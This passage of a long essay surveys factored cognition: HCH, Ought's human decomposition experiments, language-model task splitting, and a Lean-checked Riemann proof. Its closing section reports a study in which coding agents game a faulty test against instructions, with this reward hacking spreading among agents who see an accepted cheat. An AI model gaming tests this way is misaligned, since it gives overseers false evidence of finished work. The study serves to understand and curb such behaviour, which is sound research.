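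| Method | Error per step | All of 100 steps right | All of 781 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1% | 37% | 0.04% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.03% | 97% | 79% |
| Majority of three, half of the errors shared | 0.5% | 60% | 2% |

Shared errors are especially likely in HCH because every voter is a copy of Hugh and has his blind spots. Copies of one language model also share blind spots. Isolation makes shared errors even more likely, since all three voters read the same few sentences and none knows the purpose that would reveal the misunderstanding.

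The formula is too pessimistic in another respect, because it treats every step as essential. Many of the 625 leaves would hardly affect the verdict. A sensible person higher up the tree would also question a cost estimate that was a thousand times too high, though she would be less likely to question a plausible estimate for the wrong programme.

### Christiano's attempt at a precise test

The claim that a large enough tree could answer any hard question is vague, because nobody has a list of the right answers. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano instead compares the tree with other ways of reasoning. He asks whether teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. Roughly, a question-answering system is "universal" if it is better informed than any computation somewhat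 simpler than itself.

To compare the two, Christiano needs to say what each of them believes. For the system, he simply asks it. For the computation, he allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs. If a chess program plays as though it were trying to win, for instance, an observer can work out from its moves how much it "believes" a pawn is worth. The system then dominates the computation, from the observer's point of view, if for every bounded quantity *X*:

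E[*X* | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[*X*] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here E is the observer's expectation, E₁ is the system's, E₂ is the computation's, and Φ is any suitably simple fact about what the system and the computation believe. The observer continues to trust the system whatever she learns about their beliefs. If she hears that the tree predicts a 5% fall in monsoon rain and a rival program predicts a 20% fall, she expects about 5%. The system is universal if it dominates every computation in this way. No fixed system could do that, so Christiano lets the system's resources grow with the complexity of the computation it faces, ideally so that it needs only slightly more than the computation does.

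The definition makes a vague hope specific enough to argue about, but it is not yet a usable test. Christiano calls it preliminary and admits that he cannot say exactly which ways of attributing beliefs are reasonable. It also depends on the observer, because the system must know everything she knows. This is a problem for self-contained subtasks, because people have some know-how that they can use only when they see a lot of material at once, and that know-how is lost if everyone in the tree sees only small pieces. Christiano thought this problem was probably manageable, but subtle.

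He worried most about opaque computations that "just work". Suppose a search through many programs finds one that has predicted rainfall well, and nobody can explain why. A universal system would have to work out from the program's record what it had picked up about the weather. An experienced diplomat's feeling that a treaty will collapse may be similar, and a tree could learn how far to trust it from how often she had been right. A first deployment of solar geoengineering would have no comparable record. People also dispute whether HCH has a ceiling that adding more people cannot raise.

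### Who chooses the split

Rafael Harth wrote a series of essays on the theory of factored cognition. In *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth (2020) notes that he was one person who had just finished a master's degree, while Ought had several people who had worked on the problem for years. He began by asking how solving a subproblem differs from thinking about a problem for an hour, and answered that a subproblem has a short result. An hour spent on a chess position produces dozens of half-formed insights that nobody could summarize briefly, but the question of whether a particular bishop move is good may have the answer "it's terrible". A good split hides complexity by letting whoever posed the subproblem use a short answer without knowing how anyone reached it.

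Harth later argued that ordinary thinking also proceeds by subquestions, but that a thinker constantly switches between asking and answering, using each answer to decide what to ask next. He compared the person at the top of an HCH tree, who has an hour, with one person who thinks for a hundred years. If each answer increases the thinker's understanding by a fixed fraction *c*, then *t* questions multiply it by (1 + *c*)ᵗ. When *c* is 0.1, sixty questions in an hour multiply understanding by about 300. Even if the person with a hundred years gains only a thousandth as much from each question, a million questions would multiply their understanding by more than 10⁴³. The numbers are only illustrative, and Harth supported the model mainly with invented examples and his own experience of writing the essays. Still, the model explains why excellent answers from lower in the tree may not make up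 for having too little time to learn what to ask.

Harth's other objection was that people in the tree can pass on only what they write down. An analyst estimating costs may discover something more important, such as that two neighbouring states are already buying suitable aircraft, and leave it out because nobody asked. A stronger version of HCH lets Hugh return to the same copy and refer one copy to another. Harth thought this would help with missing context, but not with most of his other objections.

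Harth concluded that choosing how to split a problem is a large part of the work, perhaps most of it, and that this part seems largely impossible to split. Hugh can ask a copy, "What is the best way to approach this?", and use the reply as his plan. But Harth argued that finding the right questions may be about as hard as solving the problem, so the copy has the same difficulty as Hugh. If Hugh gets stuck halfway and asks a copy for help, he has to explain everything he has worked out so far, and the new question is no longer self-contained.

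This is a stronger objection to the claim that people can find a suitable tree than to the claim that one exists. Harth was more hopeful about debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. Highly capable debaters could start from the best subquestions, and the judge would only have to check a small part of the argument. This reasoning assumes that the debaters already understand the whole question.

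People may not need much insight to split a familiar decision, because they can reuse a split that has worked before. Any ministry would think of cost, law and risk. The question in the last branch of the geoengineering tree, what else the body could decide, is less likely to be on a ready-made list.

Harth also gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show a group of people solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook if no member knew the subject and each had at most thirty minutes. Before he wrote the essays, he would have said between 50% and 60%.

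## Ought's experiments with human participants

By the time Harth made that forecast, Ought had stopped running experiments with people. It had tried several arrangements between September 2018 and the end of 2019. Programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles, volunteers answered reading-comprehension questions through a tree of subquestions, and judges checked claims about a review they could not read. Ought used people because the machine-learning systems of the time could not do open-ended reasoning. It planned to automate the participants' work later, as Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains.

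### Relay

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran the Relay experiment, in which players worked one after another on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematical insight and a working program. An easy one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then handed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The chain ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

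103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people. After 48 hours of work, they had solved four.

The low success rate of four out of 40 is hard to interpret because most problems got little time. Ought had counted 281 turns slightly earlier, which is about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem. One of the players working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes, and the organizers had expected the relay to be much slower. Many chains therefore stopped before anyone could tell whether they would have succeeded. Because they had not run a rigorous comparison, Goldhaber and Owain Evans concluded in their write-up only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient at such problems than one person working alone.

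One chain of players solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns by building on each other's work. On another problem, the answer after thirteen turns was off by only 0.00000001, which the website still counts as wrong. In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one problem and made substantial progress, but one line of their program handled the first digit of each number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished.

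Fixing that bug was not a self-contained subtask. Correcting the line would have taken seconds, but to find it a player had to understand both the problem and a fairly long program, and ten minutes was too short for that. One participant later described a self-contained subtask from a problem about prime numbers. The problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and an earlier player had written this down as the next step. Anyone who could program could do it in ten minutes without understanding the rest. In a few other chains, the same participant opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading.

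Relay was only a loose test of factored cognition. Players could see the whole problem and everything their predecessors had written, so only time limited what they knew. They could also ignore the idea of splitting the problem and just try to solve it. Ought noted that some participants could not have solved the problems alone with unlimited time, which makes it hard to attribute their failures to splitting. Most players had few turns, and they usually needed several to learn to help the next person make progress instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves. Goldhaber said afterwards that the experiment had not been very informative about factored cognition, since it might have failed because of the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

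### Mosaic

Mosaic was closer to the tree in HCH. Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built the first version, a web app for writing trees of questions and answers, and Ought (2018) released its code. That version could not divide work among several people. Ought planned to have a human manager assign the work, but this proved harder than expected, and a developer, Zak Miller, added an automatic scheduler.

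In the later version, each participant saw one question at a time, with a time budget, and could pass part of that budget to any subquestion they asked. Mosaic could also limit the number of characters going into and out of each question. Ought later added "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, who directly answered the subquestions that seemed least likely to cause trouble. This left the ordinary participants more time for the more doubtful subquestions.

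In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each, from organizations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All but one session used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants usually had 90 seconds per question in the tree. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long, so the group finished only a few of the questions it attempted.

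This extra labour does little to weaken the decomposition thesis, because copies of a program are cheap, and twelve times the labour would be worthwhile for a decision about the planet's climate if the answer were as good. But the sessions provide little evidence on whether it would be. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It also said that splitting tasks had seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and that the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

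Participants found the 90-second limit frantic, and Ought came to prefer limits on how much people could read and write. It also learned that a group needs shared habits. For example, someone given twenty minutes for a question that deserves only two has to know whether to return the unused time, and the participants had not agreed on a rule.

Splitting a question into steps worked much better when somebody already knew a complete procedure for answering it. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested this with Affable, a program that records how a person breaks down a question and repeats the same steps on later questions. People used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation. After they had worked through two small expressions, Affable could evaluate every other expression without further help, because every expression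 needs the same few steps in some order. Nobody has a list of steps like that for working out a writer's attitude, let alone for deciding what the world owes farmers whose rains fail.

### From producing answers to checking them

Until March 2019, participants in Ought's experiments answered a question by dividing it into parts. Ought then switched to what it called factored evaluation, in which an expert would supply the answer and participants would divide the job of checking it. For instance, instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, participants would decide which of two proposed lists was better.

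Ought's first reason was that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Second, if experts or trained models can already produce good answers, rebuilding those answers from small pieces wastes effort. Third, the trees for producing an answer to any interesting question were extremely large. Finally, engineers can use a method of comparing answers as a reward signal when they train a model, whereas examples of good answers don't show how bad a slightly different answer is.

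This change makes the experiments less relevant to the claim that tools could replace a judge, because the expert who writes the answer has seen everything. The experiments are more relevant to the weaker claim that tools could help people avoid large errors. For example, delegates who receive a 300-page case for permitting solar geoengineering might have many assistants each check one step.

In the first experiments, participants played a game about album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to say what the reviewer thought of the album but could read at most 650 characters, less than the length of the review. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing, and each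 question started a new game in which another judge chose between the experts' two replies.

The trees of subquestions grew large here too. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments and 42 subquestions over more than two months and never reached a verdict on the main question. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but many of those they tried suited only the rules of this game. One strategy, from Christiano and the researcher William Saunders, was to ask both experts what procedure the judge should use, and then follow it. This partly avoids Harth's objection that a copy of Hugh would be no better than Hugh at choosing how to split a task, because the experts knew the text and the judge did not. However, one of the experts was also trying to deceive the judge. Ought thought that none of the strategies was sufficient on its own, and said it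 had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

### Judging arguments about film reviews

Ought's last experiment of this kind, reported in January 2020, replaced open-ended questioning with small arguments that had a fixed structure. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false. The expert then made the best case for the claim, even if it was false. In the fullest version, a few subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

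No judge saw the review. One judge might see a subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely the subclaim was to be true. Another might see the main claim and its subclaims, and estimate how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step.

Ought combined the estimates with a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step in its argument passes. If the judges agree that the quotations support all three subclaims but doubt that the subclaims establish the main claim, the rule rejects the main claim. To decide whether a step passes, Ought sorted the judges' estimates from low to high and compared the one at a chosen position with a chosen threshold. The position could be the middle, for instance, or near the bottom, which gives the most doubtful judge more power.

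The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 claims, of which 24 were true and 25 false. Ought also had people judge each claim with no evidence, and with quotations but no subclaims. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. The first three rows use the settings that gave the highest recall with precision above 80%, and the other rows show the fullest version under different settings.

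| What the judges saw | Estimate used | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 72nd percentile | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations | 30th percentile | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 1st percentile | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
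| One step of an argument with subclaims | 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 50th percentile | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

At its best setting, the method with subclaims accepted eleven claims, ten of them true, but it rejected the other 14 of the 24 true claims. Rejecting every claim would have been correct about 51% of the time, so the method's 69% accuracy is a real but modest improvement. Most of that improvement disappears at the last setting in the table. Ought also chose the settings after seeing the data, which tends to make the best figures higher than they would be on new claims.

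The best setting used the 1st percentile of the judges' estimates, which is practically the lowest estimate anyone gave. One very sceptical judge among about seven could therefore cause a step, and with it the whole claim, to be rejected. This helped because the judges were too trusting. Their average estimate for most steps was above 50%, even when the claim was false. They also disagreed a great deal about the same step, and an ordinary average would have let more false claims through.

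Ought concluded that factored evaluation can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones. However, the comparison with judges who saw no evidence does not show that splitting helps. Accuracy was 65% when arguments had quotations but no subclaims, and therefore only one step. It was 69% when arguments were divided into an average of 4.2 steps, but Ought says its results do not show whether the two versions differ significantly. Some judges of the divided arguments also saw slightly more text.

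The low recall is roughly what the weakest-link rule predicts. If the steps were independent and equally likely to pass, a recall of 0.42 with 4.2 steps would mean that each step of a true claim passed about 81% of the time. With 25 such steps, the method would accept fewer than one true claim in a hundred. Ought hoped that larger trees would do better because judges would make fewer mistakes on simpler steps, but the improvement per step would have to be very large to make up for the extra steps.

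### Why the judges went wrong

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With these settings, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. These seemed to support the claim, but none identified the political statement as the cause of the excitement. The second expert could not point out this gap because the rules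 allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and a quotation could not show that something was missing from the argument.

The judges of that step saw all four subclaims, so a more careful reader could have noticed the gap. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words and training judges better. Neither change would do much about a different kind of error, where the evidence needed to correct it is spread across the whole text.

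Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. One quotation called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and another mentioned "slumming brats". Both suggest teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Details throughout the review make this fairly clear, including that one of the group is a college graduate, but the experts had trouble fitting enough of them into a short rebuttal. Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text, then

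P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

So a judge who sees only the quotation has good reason to believe the claim, even though the full review gives good reason to reject it. Quotations were limited to 200 characters, while a review might have 5,000. In some cases a 300-character quotation would have been enough, but in others the relevant context was spread throughout the review.

The same difficulty made the judges reject true claims. In one review, a long paragraph describes a woman called Ruth who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but none of its sentences says much about how good the film is, so an expert would have trouble finding one to quote as evidence that the reviewer liked it. Such indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed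 to six of the twelve rejections. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed substantially to eight, so better preparation would have prevented some of the rejections.

These failures occurred on a text that anyone can read in a few minutes. The case for permitting solar geoengineering would be far longer and would probably have some weaknesses of the same kind. For example, it might spend a hundred pages on how the programme would run and never explain how it would end. An assistant checking the cost estimates would have no reason to notice the omission.

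The experiment also had flaws that could have made the method look better than it is. The experts were Ought employees who knew what the experiment was for. They wrote both the claims and the arguments, and Ought told them to choose claims that suited arguments of this size. There were too few participants, so many judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought excluded judgments from people who said this had influenced them. But the trees were small, which may have made the method look worse if Ought was right that larger ones would capture more of a reviewer's meaning.

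### Wentworth's reading and the replies

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, published the best-known criticism of these experiments in an August 2022 post. He wrote that people had "utterly failed to factor the problems well", as he would have predicted from the way real companies work. He discussed only Relay and relied mainly on one participant's story. In this story, the shared document was mostly useless, and players spent their turns catching up and repeating work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth said he thought the time limit was five minutes but wasn't sure. It was actually ten. He also warned that the post was a deliberately one-sided rant and not his considered view.

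The story is believable, and the participant who found ten-page documents had some of the same trouble. But it doesn't describe every chain, since the three players on Prize Strings did build on each other's work. Relay also can't support a general claim that people fail to split problems, because the players had almost no training and little time per problem, and some lacked the skill to solve the puzzles at all. Ought had called its experiments exploratory from the start, meant to improve its methods rather than to settle whether factored cognition works.

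Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that he too had expected Relay to go badly. Before anyone played, he had written that ten minutes seemed nearly impossible for a hard problem, and that it might take more than fifty times as long as one person working alone. For an easier problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the earlier notes and work out the answer, which is very close to what Wentworth's participant described. But Shah was more hopeful than Wentworth about large trees of AI systems. If both researchers expected the same result, it gives little reason to prefer one view to the other.

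Shah's hope depended on differences between the experiments and the systems that people might eventually build. Copies of a single model can all learn one elaborate way of working together, and the effort of developing it does not grow with the number of copies, whereas human players have to learn it one by one. A tree of copies can also be far larger than any group of volunteers. If every copy asks two subquestions, a tree with a hundred levels has about 2¹⁰⁰ copies at the bottom. Shah added that he would have been much more optimistic about Relay with thirty minutes per player.

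Wentworth accepted the argument about shared methods, and said that if so much depends on it, people should test it on humans now. He did not accept the argument about size, because organizations' problems seem to get worse as they grow, and anyone who expects the opposite at an enormous scale needs a reason. He also pointed out that everyone agrees some problems split well. The important question is whether a hard task contains even one part that people cannot split without missing something crucial. Ought's experiments did not test this directly, although the review of the film about Ruth may be a small example of such a part.

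### What Ought did next

In January 2020, Ought wrote that it hoped to build deeper arguments that could check claims about whole collections of books. No such results followed. Evans (2020) had announced the film-review experiment on the discussion site LessWrong, in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented that the results did not seem conclusive, and asked whether this was the final update, what had happened, and what it implied for factored cognition. Nobody answered under the post. LessWrong's *Ought*, an index of posts about the laboratory, includes a July 2020 report on Relay, but that experiment had ended 20 months earlier.

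Ought wrote that it had wrapped up the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and had since built a program called Elicit. In its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought's staff gave some reasons why the early experiments had been unsatisfying. Choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, they could not tell whether a simpler task would have worked or whether the method was at fault. The findings also seemed "brittle" and unlikely to hold for a system in real use. With a product that had actual users, they would at least learn which tasks mattered.

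So Ought stopped because it could not interpret its failures, not because it had found that factored cognition fails. Still, this offers little support for the second premise. After about a year of experiments, a capable group that wanted the idea to work had not shown that people could reliably split even the task of understanding a film review.

Elicit began as a tool for forecasting questions that depend more on human judgment than on data. Users could break a question into smaller ones, attach probabilities and record their reasons. Ought planned for Elicit to later suggest subquestions, and eventually whole decompositions, for the user to accept or reject. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still described factored cognition and factored evaluation as unproven.

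By 2022, Elicit had become an assistant for reviewing scientific papers, and Ought described its approach as supervising reasoning processes instead of outcomes. This meant building a system from steps that people understand and can check separately, instead of training the whole system on whether its final answers turn out well. Ought considered this a way to implement factored cognition, and thought it would suit questions whose answers nobody can check for decades, such as most questions about long-term policy. One of its examples was whether a medical study was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. A program can break this into separate questions about whether there was a placebo and whether a given paragraph mentions one. These subquestions are nearly all self-contained, unlike the question of what Ebert thought of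 a film. Ought later tested this approach with language models.

In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, which had become a separate company with $9 million in funding and most of Ought's former staff. Three independent directors, Christiano, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, made the decision, and they expected Ought to do very little for the next few years. Elicit said its mission was still to scale up good reasoning, starting with researchers, and that more than 200,000 researchers used it every month.

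Elicit has since moved away from being a bounded tool and now offers a "Research Agent". *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) describes how a user can tell the agent to look for new evidence every Monday, judge which findings change the current understanding of the topic, update a summary and report what it changed. The user still reviews the result, but the program decides what is worth the user's attention.

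## What language models achieve when work is split among them

By 2021, language models could do some of the work that Ought had given to volunteers. A researcher could run the same tree of tasks many times with models and change one thing at a time, which is hard to do with people.

### Summaries of summaries

The first large attempt came from OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang, Christiano and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The model summarized short sections, then repeatedly summarized the summaries until one covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries for the training and compared the model's attempts, which they could do quickly because they did not have to read the entire book.

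The summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of the books. A second model that used the summaries did fairly well on a standard test of questions about books and film scripts, so the summaries preserved many facts. Other details were probably lost partly because their importance may become clear only later in a book. Someone who summarizes chapter two without knowing that the gardener is the murderer may leave him out, and then nobody higher in the tree can restore him.

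Ought's own work with language models, *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), dealt with questions about scientific papers. A developer began with the simplest possible split and compared the program's answers with reference answers. For each wrong answer, the developer found the subtask that caused it, then rewrote that subtask or split it further. The splits improved the answers mostly by helping the model use long texts, though some also had it apply several lines of reasoning to one subtask.

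The developer designed nearly all of the splits, and the model made only occasional choices. So the work supports the claim that a suitable tree of subtasks exists for such questions, but provides little evidence on whether workers who see only small pieces could find it. The method also depends on reference answers, because without them the developer cannot tell which subtask failed. A body deciding on solar geoengineering would have reference answers for some factual questions but none for its main question.

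### A million steps without a mistake

The most impressive result for extreme splitting involves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *D* disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Language models working alone had usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more, because one mistake ruins the whole sequence.

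In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) made a separate request to a small, cheap model for every move. Each request contained a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next request.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose that a single answer is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the system waits for a lead of *k* votes, the probability that it gets all *s* moves right is

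[1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Errors per answer | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes | Lead of 8 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 98% |
| 1% | almost 0 | 34% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 35% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The lead the system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks take little more computation per step than short ones. Although the model's error rate was around 0.1%, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

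The formula assumes the voters' errors are independent. In an early test on 10,000 moves, two runs never made a mistake on the same move. But in the full run, the first two votes were wrong together more often than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

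The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The right move depends only on the strategy and the current position, so a worker needs no other context. Every request included the strategy. Any two correct answers are also identical, which makes votes easy to count. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested only execution (following a plan), not insight (finding one). They also acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle.

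Voting finds the answer a model gives most often, which helps only if that answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong one 60% of the time, waiting until one answer leads by three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right one from 40% to 23%. If a hundred copies of a model answered what the world owes farmers whose rains fail, a clear winner would show which opinion the model tends to give, and a larger lead would only make that tendency clearer.

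Meyerson and colleagues have begun to extend the method to insight. In a preliminary version, some copies of the model propose ways to split a task, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the pieces. This version gave promising results on multiplying long numbers, another task with a known procedure. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split into small enough steps, or would take too much computing to split.

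### When a team does better than one agent

A single agent keeps everything it has read and done in one record. A team has to pass information between its members in messages, which leave things out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines when teams do better than single agents despite this loss. The study tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing a team, and gave single agents and teams the same instructions, tools and amount of computing.

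The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where different agents can examine different figures at the same time, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent (in relative terms, so a score of 40% would become about 72%). On web browsing, a team whose members exchanged messages directly scored 9.2% higher. On a planning task in a game, where each step limits what can come next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

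Solar geoengineering involves both kinds of work. Separate agents could estimate the cost of the flights and search the treaties at the same time. Designing a programme is more like the planning task, because the length of a trial affects what it can measure, which affects when it makes sense to extend the trial, and that in turn affects how the programme could safely end.

Part of the teams' losses came from sharing a fixed amount of computing, which left less for each agent. A body deciding about the planet's climate could give every agent as much as it needs, but larger teams can still be less efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined teams building applications and found that the amount of text each agent processed was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. The amount of text processed does not measure how good the applications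 were.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent already got more than about 45% of a task right, which suggests that better models have less to gain from teams. Teams that simply combined the work of isolated agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams in which a coordinator checked the work first. Isolation helped with the Towers of Hanoi because several copies answered the same question and the system compared their answers. But when isolated agents each do a different part and nobody checks their work, a mistake in any part can reach the final result.

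### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the clearest example of a very long argument made of small, checkable pieces. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

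A proof in Lean is made of many smaller results, each with an exact statement. Anyone who needs one of these results can rely on its statement without reading its proof, and the computer can check that proof without any information about what the result is for. Proving each result is therefore a fully self-contained subtask, and because the checker is so reliable, errors do not build up as they would in a long chain of human judgments. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that an independent checker examined the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend and found no errors.

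A flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass the same checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore also covered the statement itself. Experts in number theory had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version. So the check relied on human judgment at one point, where people had to agree that a line of code stated the hypothesis as mathematicians had understood it since 1859. The geoengineering body would have to define a good decision just as exactly before any program could check its reasoning this way.

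Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge described the discovery. He had been trying to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. He guided the work to the right comparable situation in the full problem, and from there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude suggested how long to make a certain chain of constructions, and Alpöge expected the answer to astonish other mathematicians. He had also prepared for years. In a passage quoted in Borretti's *Re: Riemann* (2026), he recalled planning as a student to work on the problem decades later and trying to learn every tool that might be relevant.

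Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge's guidance. One guided success cannot show that Claude would have failed alone. But by Alpöge's own account, he chose the direction and Claude supplied much of the insight that followed. They worked together closely for months, unlike a tree of strangers who each work for fifteen minutes. Lean allows the checking of the proof to be split almost without limit, but that does not mean its discovery could have been split in the same way.

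*News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the effort to shorten the proof. The Lean community cut the original by about a fifth in a few days. Anthropic then used Claude to produce a new edition, many times shorter, which replaced it. Contributors merged more than 2,000 further edits, but the length hardly changed. Dehaye, a mathematician with a rival project to simplify the proof, concluded that the effort was stuck and needed a bigger step. The new edition may also simply have had less left to cut. Still, his explanation fits the fact that a small edit can improve a passage but can't replace the plan of the whole argument.

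Nobody yet understands the proof well. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers relied on thirteen assumptions that it did not prove. Mathematicians can accept the result anyway because the checkers give them an independent reason to believe it. The delegates would have no such reason to accept a verdict on solar geoengineering that they could not follow.

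### Cheating that spreads between agents

In the Towers of Hanoi system, no voter saw another's answer, but agents in practical systems often read and build on each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when some of that work is dishonest. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

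Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and only 7% of agents working alone broke this rule.

Other agents worked in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". When the file contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated. When it contained a cheat that the tests had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, using code they had written themselves rather than copied.

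A majority vote can make a group more or less reliable than its members, depending on how often each member cheats. If each agent in a group of three independently cheats 7% of the time, the majority cheats about 1.4% of the time. If each has seen a cheat accepted and cheats 94% of the time, the majority cheats about 99% of the time.

Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, which was nearly always labeled as rejected by the reviewer. Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and it also shows a method that works when every honest solution has failed. Permission seems to matter a good deal, because agents cheated far more often when code was labeled "accepted" than when the same code had a different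 label or none. But agents can still learn the method from a cheat that was rejected.

Vaid built networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and none of the work had an "accepted" label. Over a few rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters reached only 12%.

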